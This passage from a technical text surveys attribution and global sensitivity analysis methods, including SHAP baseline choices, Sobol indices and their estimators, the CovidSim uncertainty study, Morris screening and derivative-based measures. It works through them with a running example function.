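The two methods almost agree for small changes, where the interaction contributes little. In the last row, occlusion's scores add up to 14, but the true change is 2. The Shapley values always add up to the true change, but x2's score goes from nearly three times x1's to zero.

SHAP usually compares an input with a set of background inputs. Merrick and Taly prove that, with independent draws, the result is the average of the scores from each background input separately. For the running function, the score of x2 against a single background input r is 1.5·(1 − r2)·(1 + r3). Over the uniform distribution on [−1, 1], this score averages 1.5 but ranges from 0 to 6. Merrick and Taly use their result to put confidence intervals around SHAP scores. These intervals measure sampling error, so they narrow as one adds background inputs, but the scores against single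 background inputs still range from 0 to 6.

Many kinds of data have no obvious baseline. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change an attribution. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) observes that in physics, zero may not be a permissible value for a density. It advises researchers to report the baseline with every attribution, since maps made with different baselines need not be correlated.

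Standard quality scores may not determine which baseline to use either. *OperatorSHAP* compared a zero baseline with a mean baseline on two physical problems and found little difference in how faithful the explanations were. But it scored each explanation against a reference calculated with that explanation's own baseline, so both could score well even if they differed from each other. More computation would not remove the difference, because changing the background dataset changes the distribution that SHAP approximates (*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, 2026).

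A bank could use simulated recession applicants as its background data. SHAP would then divide up the difference between today's applicant and those applicants, which is a large and relevant change. The result would still explain today's score and would not predict what that score will become. In the running function, the output at (1, 1, 1) would stay at 4 if x2 and x3 both moved to −1, although the zero baseline gives them scores of 1.5 each, which might suggest that the output would fall.

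### Five choices behind an attribution

Sarpong and Commey organise local attribution methods by five choices that users rarely see. All five affect the running function at (1, 1, 1):

| Choice | What the analyst decides | Effect in the running function |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What output to assign when features are absent | With dependent inputs, knowing x2 could change the expected value of an absent x3 |
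| Reference | What to compare the input with | Shapley values are (1, 1.5, 1.5) against zeros and (2, 0, 0) against −1s |
| Path | Which route to take from the reference to the input | From zeros, moving x2 before x3 gives x3 all 3 points of the product |
| Perturbation distribution | Which changed inputs to try and how to weight them | LIME's score for x2 ranges from 1.5 to 3 |
| Conservation rule | How to divide the output on its way back through the network | Some rule must split the product's 3 points between x2 and x3 |

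*Layer-wise relevance propagation* starts with the output and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Its central rule, the conservation rule, is that the total stays constant.

Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment with six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that such disagreement reveals something about the model only to the extent that the methods make the same choices. Occlusion and Shapley values disagree about x2 in the running function, and both calculations are correct. Sarpong and Commey accept that scores should depend on the baseline, and object only when researchers don't state the baseline or present the result as canonical. They propose a ten-item reporting checklist, which would make explanations easier to reproduce and compare but would do little to stop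 a lender from trying several respectable baselines and reporting the one that gives the most convenient reasons.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that serve as a standard example of chaos. They used the equations to derive separate reference answers for gradients, for attributions with a built-in baseline and for attributions with a chosen baseline. The three families of methods turned out to measure different things, which supports the view that there is no single correct attribution.

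The network's forecasts explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data, but its sensitivities and attributions could differ most from the physical references where its forecasts were most accurate. The references describe the physics, not the network, so these differences may reflect what the network learned as much as any fault in the explanation methods.

### The dispute over SHAP's global background

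*VARSHAP* criticises SHAP for drawing replacements from the whole dataset, because the scores for one person can then depend on how the model treats very different people. It keeps the Shapley formula but draws replacements for the absent features from a Gaussian centred on their actual values. The quantity it divides among the features, v(S), is the variance of the output while the features in S stay fixed. A feature matters if fixing it removes much of the variance.

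For the running function with noise of standard deviation s, the sizes of the VARSHAP scores at (0, 0, 0) are s² for x1 and 4.5·s⁴ for each of x2 and x3. The score for x1 is about 22 times as large as the score for x2 when s = 0.1, but 4.5 times smaller when s = 1, so this method also depends on the size of the change. The scores also don't show whether raising an input increases or decreases the output. For example, x2 gets the same score at (1, 1, 1), where raising it increases the output, as at (1, 1, −1), where raising it decreases the output. This follows from a requirement in the paper that increases and decreases count equally.

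The main evidence in *VARSHAP* comes from simulated patients in three groups. In one dataset, everyone's outcome follows Y = X1 + 0.2·X2. In another, group C follows Y = X1 − 0.05·X1·X2 instead. The explanations are for a patient at the centre of group A, where the formula is the same in both datasets. SHAP's score for X2 was positive in the first dataset and negative in the second, while VARSHAP's and LIME's scores barely changed. The same happened when the exact formulas replaced the trained networks, so training errors were not the cause. In a further test with Y = |X1 + X2|, LIME gave substantial credit to an irrelevant third feature, but SHAP and VARSHAP did not.

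The paper also ranked the methods on three real datasets with twelve measures. The best VARSHAP settings had an average rank of 3.39, against 3.74 for KernelSHAP with background data and 5.51 or worse for LIME. VARSHAP did best on conciseness and on most measures of stability. On the measures of faithfulness, which check whether changing high-scoring features affects the output, the winner depended on what the tests replaced features with. KernelSHAP came first on all three with random values, and LIME came first on all three with black.

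A defender of SHAP can reply that it is working as intended on the simulated patients. SHAP divides the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction among the features. Changing the formula for group C generally changes the average, and therefore the difference. This defense is supported by Merrick and Taly's view that a SHAP explanation is a contrast with particular reference inputs, so anyone who wants a different contrast should choose different references. VARSHAP also uses some global data, since it scales the noise for each feature by that feature's variance in the training set.

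Ghalebikesabi and colleagues offer a compromise, *Neighbourhood SHAP*, which keeps SHAP's formula but gives more weight to background inputs near the one being explained. They test it on a function that equals 2·x2² when x1 is positive and −x2² otherwise. Ordinary SHAP and LIME give x1 the same score however far it is from the jump at zero, whereas Neighbourhood SHAP's score shrinks with distance. The method becomes KernelSHAP when the neighbourhood is very wide, and all the scores go to zero when it is very narrow. They suggest plotting the scores over a range of widths, which requires no extra model runs because only the weights change.

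Neighbourhood SHAP is meant to complement ordinary SHAP, and one example from its paper shows why both can be useful. If an output is higher than the average for the whole dataset but lower than the outputs for similar inputs, a feature can have a positive score in ordinary SHAP and a negative score in Neighbourhood SHAP. A refused applicant who wants to know what distinguishes them from other applicants needs ordinary SHAP, while someone checking how the model treats nearly identical applicants needs Neighbourhood SHAP.

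Fel and colleagues go further towards a global analysis, while still explaining a single image. They darken all of its regions at once by random amounts, from untouched to black, and use Sobol's method to divide the variance of the class score among the regions and their interactions. For a picture of a lynx, the tips of the ears mattered mainly when an eye was also visible. The changes are large, but every input is a darkened copy of the same photograph.

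## Varying all inputs together

In a global analysis, modellers run the model at many points drawn from the whole input distribution and find which inputs account for the spread in the outputs. Many modellers instead use one-at-a-time analysis, moving each input in turn from its central value to the ends of its range.

### Where one-at-a-time points lie

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, made a geometric argument against this practice. Suppose three inputs each have a range of length 1, so that the possible combinations fill a cube. Starting from the centre, one can move a single input by at most ½, which leads to the middle of a face and never to a corner. All the points therefore lie within the sphere that just touches the six faces, and this sphere fills about half of the cube. For an even number of inputs d, the share is

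π^(d/2) / [2^d · (d/2)!].

With ten inputs it is 0.0025, or a quarter of one percent. With twenty it is about one part in 40 million.

The sphere overstates the region the runs explore, because the points lie only on the lines through its centre parallel to the cube's edges. But any practical number of runs leaves most of a ten-dimensional space empty, so the sphere's small volume alone does not discredit the method. The more serious problem is that a one-at-a-time analysis puts every run inside the sphere, where only two or three of a thousand points drawn at random from the whole cube would fall. If all ten inputs move together, they leave the sphere once each has gone about a third of the way from the centre to its limit.

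If a model's output is a sum of separate functions of each input, varying one input at a time reveals everything, given enough steps along each line. If inputs interact, it can miss what matters most. Saltelli's short article *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (UABDivulga, 2016) gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for particular combinations of inputs. For the running function f = x1 + 3·x2·x3, moving each input in turn from (0, 0, 0) to −1 and 1 gives outputs of −1 and 1 for x1 and 0 every time for x2 and x3. The analyst would conclude that x2 and x3 are irrelevant and that the output stays between −1 and 1, when it actually ranges from −4 to 4.

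### How common the practice is

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, reviewed the twenty most-cited papers on sensitivity analysis from 2012 to 2017 in each of 19 subject areas. After removing unsuitable papers, they found that 42% of the remaining 280 failed to explore the input space properly.

That figure leaves out papers whose method was unclear. It also seems to count a paper once for each subject it belongs to, because the subject totals in the 2017 preprint by Saltelli and colleagues add up to 215 one-at-a-time analyses and 297 global ones, which gives 42%. When each of the 280 papers is counted once, 34% changed one input at a time, 41% used a global method, and 25% had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. In economics and finance, eight of the 18 papers used one-at-a-time analysis and five used global analysis.

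Saltelli's article in UABDivulga had put the share of faulty analyses at 96% for 2014. The two numbers were counted differently. The earlier study searched a much larger literature for the names of global methods, so it missed simple ones such as inspecting scatterplots and included papers that use "sensitivity analysis" to mean something else.

The review's evidence does not fully support the word "false" in its title. Saltelli and colleagues classified methods and did not rerun any of the models. They found that only 7% of the papers used a clearly linear model, while 61% used a clearly nonlinear one. This shows that most of the one-at-a-time analyses lacked a justification, but it does not show how many produced a wrong ranking.

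They suggest several reasons why people still vary one input at a time. When only one input changes, any change in the output must come from that input, so the result is easy to interpret. Changing many inputs at once makes a simulator more likely to crash, although crashes are useful for finding errors in the code. A global analysis may also produce such a wide range of outcomes that the people who commissioned the model would prefer not to see it.

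### Splitting the variance

The best-known global method uses Hoeffding's decomposition, which writes the model as a sum of terms for single inputs, pairs, triples and so on:

f(x) = f0 + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj) + … + f1…d(x1, …, xd).

The constant f0 is the average output over the whole input distribution. The other terms come from conditional averages. Let E[f | xi] be the average output when xi has a given value and all the other inputs vary. Then

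fi(xi) = E[f | xi] − f0,

fij(xi, xj) = E[f | xi, xj] − fi(xi) − fj(xj) − f0,

and the larger terms follow the same pattern. Each term contains only what the smaller ones leave unexplained.

This construction makes every term average to zero over any one of its own inputs. For example, averaging fij over xj turns E[f | xi, xj] into E[f | xi] and removes fj, which leaves E[f | xi] − fi − f0, and that is zero. Now take two different terms and multiply them together. At least one input appears in one term but not in the other, and averaging over that input first makes the whole product zero. So if one squares f − f0 and takes the average, all the cross-products vanish and only the squares remain:

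Var(f) = Σ Vi + Σ Vij + … + V1…d,

where each V is the variance of the corresponding term. The argument requires the output to have a finite variance and the inputs to be independent. With dependent inputs, the cross-products need not vanish.

In the running function, each input is uniform on [−1, 1] and so has an average of 0 and a variance of 1/3. The average output f0 is 0. Holding x1 fixed and averaging over the others leaves x1, so f1 = x1. Holding x2 fixed leaves 3·x2 times the average of x3, which is 0, so f2 = 0, and f3 = 0 for the same reason. The only other term that isn't zero is f23 = 3·x2·x3. The variances are

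V1 = 1/3, V23 = 9 · (1/3) · (1/3) = 1, and Var(f) = 1/3 + 1 = 4/3.

Dividing a term's variance by the total gives its *Sobol index*. The *first-order index* of an input is the share of the variance that is due to that input acting alone:

Si = Var(E[f | xi]) / Var(f).

For the running function the first-order indices are (0.25, 0, 0). The remaining 0.75 belongs to the pair x2 and x3.

With many inputs, there are too many terms to list. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, which describes a software package for these calculations, note that ten inputs already produce 1,023 terms, 45 of them for pairs. In 1996 Homma and Saltelli therefore proposed the *total index*, which adds up all the terms that contain a given input:

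Ti = E[Var(f | all inputs except xi)] / Var(f).

The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when every input except xi is fixed. For the running function, the total indices are (0.25, 0.75, 0.75). They add up to 1.75 because the interaction between x2 and x3 counts toward both of their indices.

### What the indices reveal

Like the gradient at (0, 0, 0), the first-order indices are zero for x2 and x3. An analyst can vary every input over its whole range, use a million runs, and still give a score of zero to the two inputs that produce three quarters of the variance. This happens because the index for x2 averages its effect over all values of x3, so the positive and negative effects cancel. The analyst can at least tell from the first-order indices that something is missing, since they add up to only 0.25 and the shortfall from 1 is the share of the variance due to interactions.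 The gradient (1, 0, 0) gives no such indication.

A scatterplot of the output against x2 shows the same thing. The average output is about 0 in every narrow vertical strip, so the first-order index is zero. But the points spread out towards the left and right edges, with the standard deviation of the output rising from 0.58 when x2 is 0 to 1.83 when x2 is −1 or 1.

The first-order index is the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if one learned the true value of an input and fixed it there. People often leave out "on average", but the effect depends on the value. In this example, fixing x2 at c gives a variance of 1/3 + 3c², which is a quarter of the original variance at c = 0 and two and a half times the original at c = 1. The average over all values of c is 4/3, the same as the original variance, so the index is zero.

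The first-order index helps an analyst decide which uncertain input to measure better, and the total index helps decide which inputs are safe to ignore. A total index of zero means that the input does not affect the output anywhere in the distribution, except in cases with zero probability. Discarding inputs because of low first-order indices would reduce the running function to x1 alone.

Neither index gives the direction of an effect. The function x1 − 3·x2·x3 has the same indices as the running function, but moving from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) lowers its output by 2, while the same move raises the running function's output by 4. A bank could learn from the indices which inputs to examine in a recession, but not whether scores would rise or fall.

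The indices can also change considerably when the analyst computes them for the decision instead of the output. Suppose a rule approves every case with an output above 0 and codes approvals as 1 and refusals as 0. The first-order indices of the decision are about (0.22, 0, 0), much as before, but the total indices are (0.54, 0.70, 0.70). The total index of x1 has more than doubled, although x1 does not interact with anything in the formula. The threshold creates an interaction, because x1 cannot change the decision when 3·x2·x3 is 2 or −2 but determines it when 3·x2·x3 is close to 0.

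Variance may be the wrong summary of a model's output. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) notes that Sobol indices measure fluctuations around the mean and are less suitable for studying the median or the tails. A risk manager concerned with the worst 1% of outcomes could get a misleading ranking of the inputs from them.

### Estimating the indices

For most models, analysts can't calculate these averages exactly, so they estimate them from model runs. The standard procedure starts with two tables, A and B. Each contains N random points, with a row for each point and a column for each input. For each input i, analysts then make a table Ci by copying A and replacing its column i with column i from B. With d inputs, there are d + 2 tables, so running the model on every row takes N(d + 2) runs.

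Several formulas turn the outputs into indices. The ones that Jansen published in 1999 are

Ti ≈ [1/(2N)] · Σ [f(A) − f(Ci)]² / V,

Si ≈ 1 − [1/(2N)] · Σ [f(B) − f(Ci)]² / V,

where the sums run over the N rows and V is the estimated variance of the output. They rely on the fact that the average squared difference between two independent draws from a distribution is twice its variance. Matching rows of A and Ci differ only in input i, so half their average squared difference is the variance due to i when all else is fixed. Matching rows of B and Ci share only input i, so half their average squared difference is the variance that remains when i is fixed. Subtracting this share from 1 leaves the first-order index.

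Here is the calculation for a single row of the running function:

| Table | Inputs | Output | ½ · (difference from A)² | ½ · (difference from B)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 0.5, −0.4) | −0.40 | | |
| B | (−0.6, −0.8, 0.5) | −1.80 | | |
| C1 | (−0.6, 0.5, −0.4) | −1.20 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| C2 | (0.2, −0.8, −0.4) | 1.16 | 1.22 | 4.38 |
| C3 | (0.2, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.95 | 0.91 | 3.78 |

Over many rows, the differences from A average 1/3, 1 and 1, and dividing these by 4/3 gives the total indices. The differences from B average 1, 4/3 and 4/3, which gives first-order indices of 0.25, 0 and 0. Each comparison with A changes one input, as in ordinary one-at-a-time analysis, but the changes start from N points across the input space instead of from the centre.

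The error of such estimates shrinks with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many runs. With N = 1,000, or 5,000 runs for three inputs, the standard error of x2's total index is about 0.04, ignoring the error in V. The standard error of its first-order index is about 0.05, and since the true value is 0, the estimate will often be slightly negative. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) recommends Owen's formula for first-order indices below about 0.1. This formula avoids the bias of the classical one but needs four sets of inputs instead of two.

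Estimating an index for every possible group of inputs takes about 2^d times N model runs, where d is the number of inputs and N is the sample size, according to *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025). For ten inputs and N = 1,000, that is about a million runs, compared with 12,000 for the first-order and total indices alone.

Jansen's formula for the total index is a common choice because it averages squares and so cannot be negative. *Estimation and model errors in Gaussian-process-based Sensitivity Analysis of functional outputs* (2025) adds that the formula gives exactly zero for an input with no effect. Researchers still use both of Jansen's formulas, for example in *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026), which cites their stability for strongly nonlinear models.

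Puy, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, tested eight formulas for the total index on thousands of randomly assembled functions with 3 to 100 inputs. They also varied the number of runs, the input distributions and the measure of success, because the results of earlier comparisons had often depended on these choices. Jansen's formula and three others ranked the inputs well, with a median correlation of about 0.9 between the estimated and true rankings. The other four had median correlations between 0.2 and 0.35, and sometimes produced total indices outside the possible range of 0 to 1. Jansen's formula ranked inputs well even with 2 to 20 runs per input, and almost perfectly with 40 to 60. The comparison may favour it slightly, since the "true" indices were estimated with Jansen's formula on a larger sample.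 Estimating the indices accurately also takes more runs than ranking the inputs correctly.

The choice of points also affects how accurate the estimates are. Random points form clusters and leave gaps. *Quasi-random* sequences, including one that Sobol' devised in the 1960s, place each new point so that the whole set covers the space more evenly. In the comparison by Puy and colleagues, seven of the eight formulas estimated the indices more accurately with quasi-random points. In the *sensobol* paper, Puy and colleagues warn that ordinary random points may do better when interactions among many inputs are important, but they still recommend quasi-random points for a function whose behaviour is unknown. Fel and colleagues combined quasi-random points with Jansen's formula to explain image classifiers.

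### The CovidSim study

CovidSim is a program from Imperial College London that simulates an epidemic person by person, with contacts in households, schools, universities and workplaces. In 2020 it helped shift British policy from herd immunity towards suppressing the virus. *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021) examines how uncertainty about the program's inputs affected its forecasts of deaths.

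The program had 940 input parameters, counting every entry in a list separately. Many played no part in simulating COVID-19 at the time, such as those for vaccination. With advice from the Imperial team, Edeling and colleagues chose 60 to vary at some stage. They sorted the parameters into groups for interventions, the disease and geography, and ran three exploratory analyses. They then kept every parameter that their sampling procedure had singled out at least once, which left 19. Each got a uniform distribution, with limits based on data or expert opinion. Some examples:

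| Parameter | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Latent period, from infection to becoming infectious (days) | 4.59 | 3 to 6 |
| Delay before isolation of cases starts (days) | 1 | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| Relative contact rate under social distancing | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| Proportion of infected people with symptoms | 0.66 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Household compliance with quarantine | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.9 |

One of the 19 inputs represents a list of contact rates by age group. Varying each rate separately would have destroyed the age pattern, so Edeling and colleagues raised all the rates to the same power and varied that power.

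Edeling and colleagues used 3,000 runs for each scenario. They fitted a polynomial to the simulator's outputs and calculated the Sobol indices from its coefficients. They began with a single value for every input and added values step by step for whichever inputs or combinations the polynomial predicted worst. With 19 inputs, 3,000 runs would have allowed only about 140 rows in the procedure with tables A and B, and a grid with two values of each input would have needed 524,288 runs.

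This saves many runs when only a few inputs matter, but it can miss interactions because the procedure tries a combination of two inputs only after it has added each of them separately. For the running function, starting from (0, 0, 0), it would find no error from moving x2 or x3 alone, so it would not try them together. CovidSim's inputs are less likely to cancel so exactly, but the study could not detect interactions involving any parameter it had left out.

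In both main scenarios, schools and universities closed, suspected cases isolated, their households went into quarantine and everyone practised social distancing. The closures and social distancing started and stopped when weekly admissions to intensive care crossed set thresholds. In the first scenario, each infected person would infect 2.4 others at the start of the epidemic, and the thresholds were low. In the second, the figure was 2.6 and the thresholds were much higher.

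The same three inputs dominated in both scenarios. The latent period was briefly the most important early on, when there were few cases and the speed of growth depended on how soon people became infectious. After that, the effectiveness of social distancing and the delay before case isolation mattered most. Together the three accounted for about 50% of the variance in cumulative deaths in the first scenario and 67% in the second. All 19 first-order indices summed to a little under 80% in the first and about 90% in the second, so interactions played a fairly small part.

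In a model this close to additive, a careful one-at-a-time analysis might well have found the same leading inputs. But it could not have shown that interactions were small, and an analyst would not have known in advance that the method was safe to use.

The study also showed that a single forecast can leave out a wide range of possible outcomes. In the first scenario, the current version of CovidSim predicted 9,500 deaths with the default inputs. The average over the input distribution was almost twice the figure in the original 2020 report, and some unlikely combinations gave five or six times as many deaths. Part of the increase may come from the input ranges, several of which extend much further on one side of the default than on the other. For example, the delay before isolation has a default of one day but an average of two.

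Edeling and colleagues compared the relative spread of CovidSim's outputs (the standard deviation divided by the mean) with the average relative spread of its inputs. The outputs' relative spread was about three times as large as the inputs' in the first scenario and twice as large in the second. CovidSim also uses random numbers to simulate contacts, but changing only these had a much smaller effect than changing the 19 inputs.

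Even so, neither distribution of forecasts matched the actual number of deaths well. The simulated epidemic started too slowly, and CovidSim did not explicitly model the virus's spread in hospitals and care homes, which was significant in Britain. The analysis also held the initial infection rate and the intensive-care thresholds fixed within each scenario, although the results were very sensitive to the choice of scenario. The Sobol indices divide up only the variance that the 19 inputs produce in CovidSim, so they cannot show how much a process missing from the program mattered in reality.

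### Why simulators suit the method

CovidSim has far more inputs than most textbook examples, but it has the features that make variance-based analysis practical. Its inputs have names and meanings, so epidemiologists can argue about whether a latent period of three to six days is reasonable. Most inputs can vary separately and still make sense together. For example, a disease could have a long latent period whether or not households comply with quarantine. The results are also useful because an input with a high first-order index is worth measuring better.

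Other simulators have a manageable number of inputs from the start. Puy and colleagues mention one environmental model with 50 inputs and another with 111. With N = 1,000, the standard procedure would take 52,000 runs for the first and 113,000 for the second, which is practical if a run takes a second but not if it takes a day.

An image classifier has tens of thousands of inputs or more, and a single pixel has no meaning that would justify giving it its own range. Drawing every pixel independently between black and white produces visual noise, so the resulting indices would describe how the classifier responds to noise. The bank's loan model is closer to a simulator, with perhaps a few dozen named inputs, and a stress scenario could supply ranges for some of them. But those inputs depend on one another, and the standard procedure requires independent inputs.

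## Screening inputs and averaging gradients

Sobol indices can take thousands of model runs even for a few inputs. Two global measures that need less computation repeat a local calculation, either a one-at-a-time step or a gradient, at many points across the input distribution. Analysts use them mostly for *screening*, which means finding the inputs that matter too little to keep in a more demanding analysis. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) recommends that engineers first screen for the dominant variables globally, then use local attribution on regions of special interest, such as failures.

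### Morris walks

Max Morris published his screening method in 1991. The analyst picks a random starting point, changes one input by a fixed step and reruns the model. The next step changes a different input without undoing the first change, and the walk ends when every input has moved once. Dividing each change in output by the change in input gives an *elementary effect*:

EEi = [f(x with xi moved by Δ) − f(x)] / Δ.

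Here is one walk for the running function f = x1 + 3·x2·x3, with steps of 1:

| Inputs | Output | Input moved | Elementary effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.6, −0.4, 0.5) | −1.2 | (start) | |
| (−0.6, 0.6, 0.5) | 0.3 | x2, up | 1.5 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0.5) | 1.3 | x1, up | 1 |
| (0.4, 0.6, −0.5) | −0.5 | x3, down | 1.8 |

Four runs give three effects, because each point in the middle of the walk ends one step and begins the next. With d inputs and R walks, the method takes R(d + 1) runs. Ten walks for a loan model with 30 inputs would take 310 runs.

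Morris summarised each input's effects by their mean and their standard deviation, or *spread*. The mean can mislead. The elementary effect of x2 is 3·x3, which is positive as often as it is negative, so it averages to zero. In 2007 Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli proposed averaging the absolute values instead. If the walks sample every input uniformly over its range, the results are:

| Input | Mean effect | Mean absolute effect | Spread |
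|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.73 |
| x3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.73 |

The mean absolute effect ranks x2 and x3 above x1, as the total indices do. The gradient at (0, 0, 0) and the first-order indices are zero for both x2 and x3. Ten walks, or 40 runs, would estimate x2's mean absolute effect of 1.5 with a standard error of about 0.27, which is rough but enough to show that x2 matters.

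A spread of zero means that a step in the input had the same effect wherever the analyst tried it, so the output appears to be linear in that input and free of interactions with it. A large spread means that the effect depends on the starting point, whether through the other inputs, as it does here, or through the input's own value. In the function x1 + 1.5·x2², x2 does not interact with x1, but small steps in x2 give the same mean absolute effect of 1.5 and the same spread of 1.73. The analyst needs further runs to tell the two cases apart.

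The signed mean is also worth keeping. For x1 it equals the mean absolute effect, so every step moved the output in the same direction. For x2 it is zero, which shows that a rise in x2 can push the output either way. A bank would want to know this about any input that a recession is likely to change.

Elementary effects depend on the units of the inputs. In a loan model, the effect per dollar of income will look tiny next to the effect per missed payment, so analysts usually rescale every input to the same range first. The inputs to the function in the running example already have the same range.

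The size of the step matters too. Morris drew his points from a grid with a few levels per input. On a grid with the four levels −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, the mean absolute effect of x2 would be 2 instead of 1.5, because half of the points lie at the ends of the range. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, object that the steps are comparable in length to the whole range, so the method cannot detect finer features of the model. For instance, sin(2πx) repeats every unit, so steps of 1 would never show that x has any effect. But missing small features may be an advantage for someone who wants to know about large changes.

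### The average squared derivative

If the steps become very short, the elementary effects turn into derivatives. Sobol' and Kucherenko proposed squaring the derivative and averaging it over the input distribution:

νi = E[(∂f/∂xi)²].

Measures of this sort are called *derivative-based global sensitivity measures*. In the running example, the derivative for x1 is always 1. The derivative for x2 is 3·x3, and its square averages 9 · (1/3) = 3. The values are therefore (1, 3, 3).

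Squaring prevents positive and negative slopes from cancelling, and it also connects the measure to the total index. For independent inputs, with xi uniform between a and b,

Ti ≤ [(b − a)²/π²] · νi / Var(f).

The proof fixes every input except xi, which leaves a function of one variable, and subtracts that function's average. The result, u, has an average of zero. It can only have a large variance if it is steep somewhere, since it must get from its low values to its high ones within a fixed distance. The *Poincaré inequality* makes this exact. On an interval of length L, the average of u² is at most L²/π² times the average squared slope. Averaging both sides over the other inputs turns the left side into the numerator of the total index and the right side into L²·νi/π². Dividing by the variance of the output completes the proof. The constant cannot be any smaller, because the two sides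 are equal when u is half a cosine wave, from peak to trough.

For the running function, L is 2 and the variance is 4/3, so the bound is 0.304·νi. Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, also give a bound that puts less weight on slopes near the ends of the range. On [−1, 1] it is

Ti ≤ E[½·(1 − xi²)·(∂f/∂xi)²] / Var(f).

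| Input | νi | Ordinary bound | Weighted bound | True total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x2 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| x3 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The weighted bound is exact because the output is linear in each input when the others stay fixed. For any such function, the ordinary bound is 12/π², or about 1.22, times the true index.

Kucherenko and Song state the theorem for continuously differentiable functions. The proof also works for functions with corners, such as ReLU networks, as long as they have no jumps and the squared derivative has a finite average. The requirement that inputs be independent is harder to drop, because the total index comes from a decomposition that assumes it.

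Other input distributions need different constants. For a normal distribution, the constant is the variance. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, extended the result to a broad class of continuous distributions. Their general formula can give a constant larger than necessary, such as (b − a)² for a uniform input, which is about ten times the best constant. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) notes that some heavy-tailed distributions, where extreme values are fairly common, satisfy no inequality of this kind. The remedy is again to weight the derivatives.

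These measures are attractive because they need little computation. Kucherenko and Iooss put the computation for a backward pass at no more than four to six model runs, so a thousand gradients take at most about as much as 6,000 runs, whether the model has ten inputs or ten thousand. The averages also tend to converge with fewer sample points than total indices do. In the running function, estimating the total index of x2 with Jansen's formula takes about four times as many sample points as estimating ν2 to the same relative precision. Without backward passes, much of the saving disappears because N gradients then take N(d + 1) runs.

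Kucherenko and Iooss also describe lower bounds, and conclude that the upper and lower bounds together usually give a good practical estimate of the total index. The bounds are less informative for the running function. They place the index of x1 between 0.12 and 0.30, but the lower bound for x2 is 0 because it depends on the average signed derivative. The analyst would learn only that the index of x2 is between 0 and 0.91.

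### Ripples, steep steps and jumps

A function can have steep slopes without varying much. Adding a small ripple, 0.1·sin(50·x1), to the running function changes the output by at most 0.1, and the total index of x1 stays at 0.25. But the slope of the ripple reaches 5, so ν1 rises from 1 to about 13.4 and the bound from 0.30 to about 4. Since no index can exceed 1, the bound is useless. The ranking is wrong too, because x1 appears to matter more than four times as much as x2. Image classifiers may well have this problem, since their derivatives can change sharply between two pictures that look identical.

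A milder example is a standard test function that multiplies eight V-shaped terms, some much steeper than others. For its most important input, Kucherenko and Iooss report a bound of 3.83 against a true index of 0.79. Every other input's bound was too large by the same factor of nearly five, so the bounds ranked the inputs correctly. The bound for each of the four least important inputs was 0.0005, small enough to show that an analyst can ignore them. A loose bound can still be good for screening if the inputs to discard have small derivatives everywhere. Kucherenko and Iooss warn that for highly nonlinear models, the derivative-based ranking of the important inputs can differ greatly from their ranking by total index.

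Steep steps also make the bound loose. Suppose a function of one input on [−1, 1] is 0 on the left, 1 on the right, and rises in a straight line between them over a width w. The input accounts for all of the variance, so its total index is 1. The bound is about 8 when w is 0.1 and about 81 when w is 0.01, and it grows without limit as the step gets steeper.

At a width of 0.01, sampling is also a problem. Only one random point in 200 lands on the slope, and the others all have a derivative of zero. With 100 points, there is a 60% chance that none lands on the slope, which makes the estimated bound 0. The theorem holds for the true average of the squared derivative, but an estimate from a small sample can fall below the index it is supposed to cap. Kucherenko and Iooss saw this in a four-input test with fewer than 30 points.

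If the step becomes a true jump, the derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. The calculation then gives 0 no matter how many points one uses. The theorem does not apply in this case, but the software's output may not show this.

A yes-or-no decision changes only in such jumps. If a rule approves every case in which the running function is above 0, the total indices of the decision are (0.54, 0.70, 0.70), yet all of its derivatives are zero. The output of any model built from ordinary decision trees also has zero derivatives, because it is flat between the splits. Morris walks are safer here because their long steps often cross the threshold, and each crossing changes the decision.

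### Combining the derivatives of several inputs

So far each derivative has stood alone. Averaging the products of pairs of derivatives gives the table

C = E[∇f ∇fᵀ],

whose diagonal entries are the νi. Its eigenvectors are directions in the input space, and each eigenvalue is the average squared slope of the output along that direction. If only a few eigenvalues are large, the output barely changes along the remaining directions, and the analyst can study the model along those few. They span what researchers call the *active subspace*.

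Suppose a loan model's score depends only on income minus debt. Both inputs have large derivatives, so neither is safe to discard, but C has only one non-zero eigenvalue, and a plot of the score along the corresponding direction shows the model's full behavior. The running function can't be reduced this way without losing information. Its table C has 1, 3 and 3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the two directions with the largest eigenvalues lie in the plane of x2 and x3, and keeping only those two would lose x1 and a quarter of the variance.

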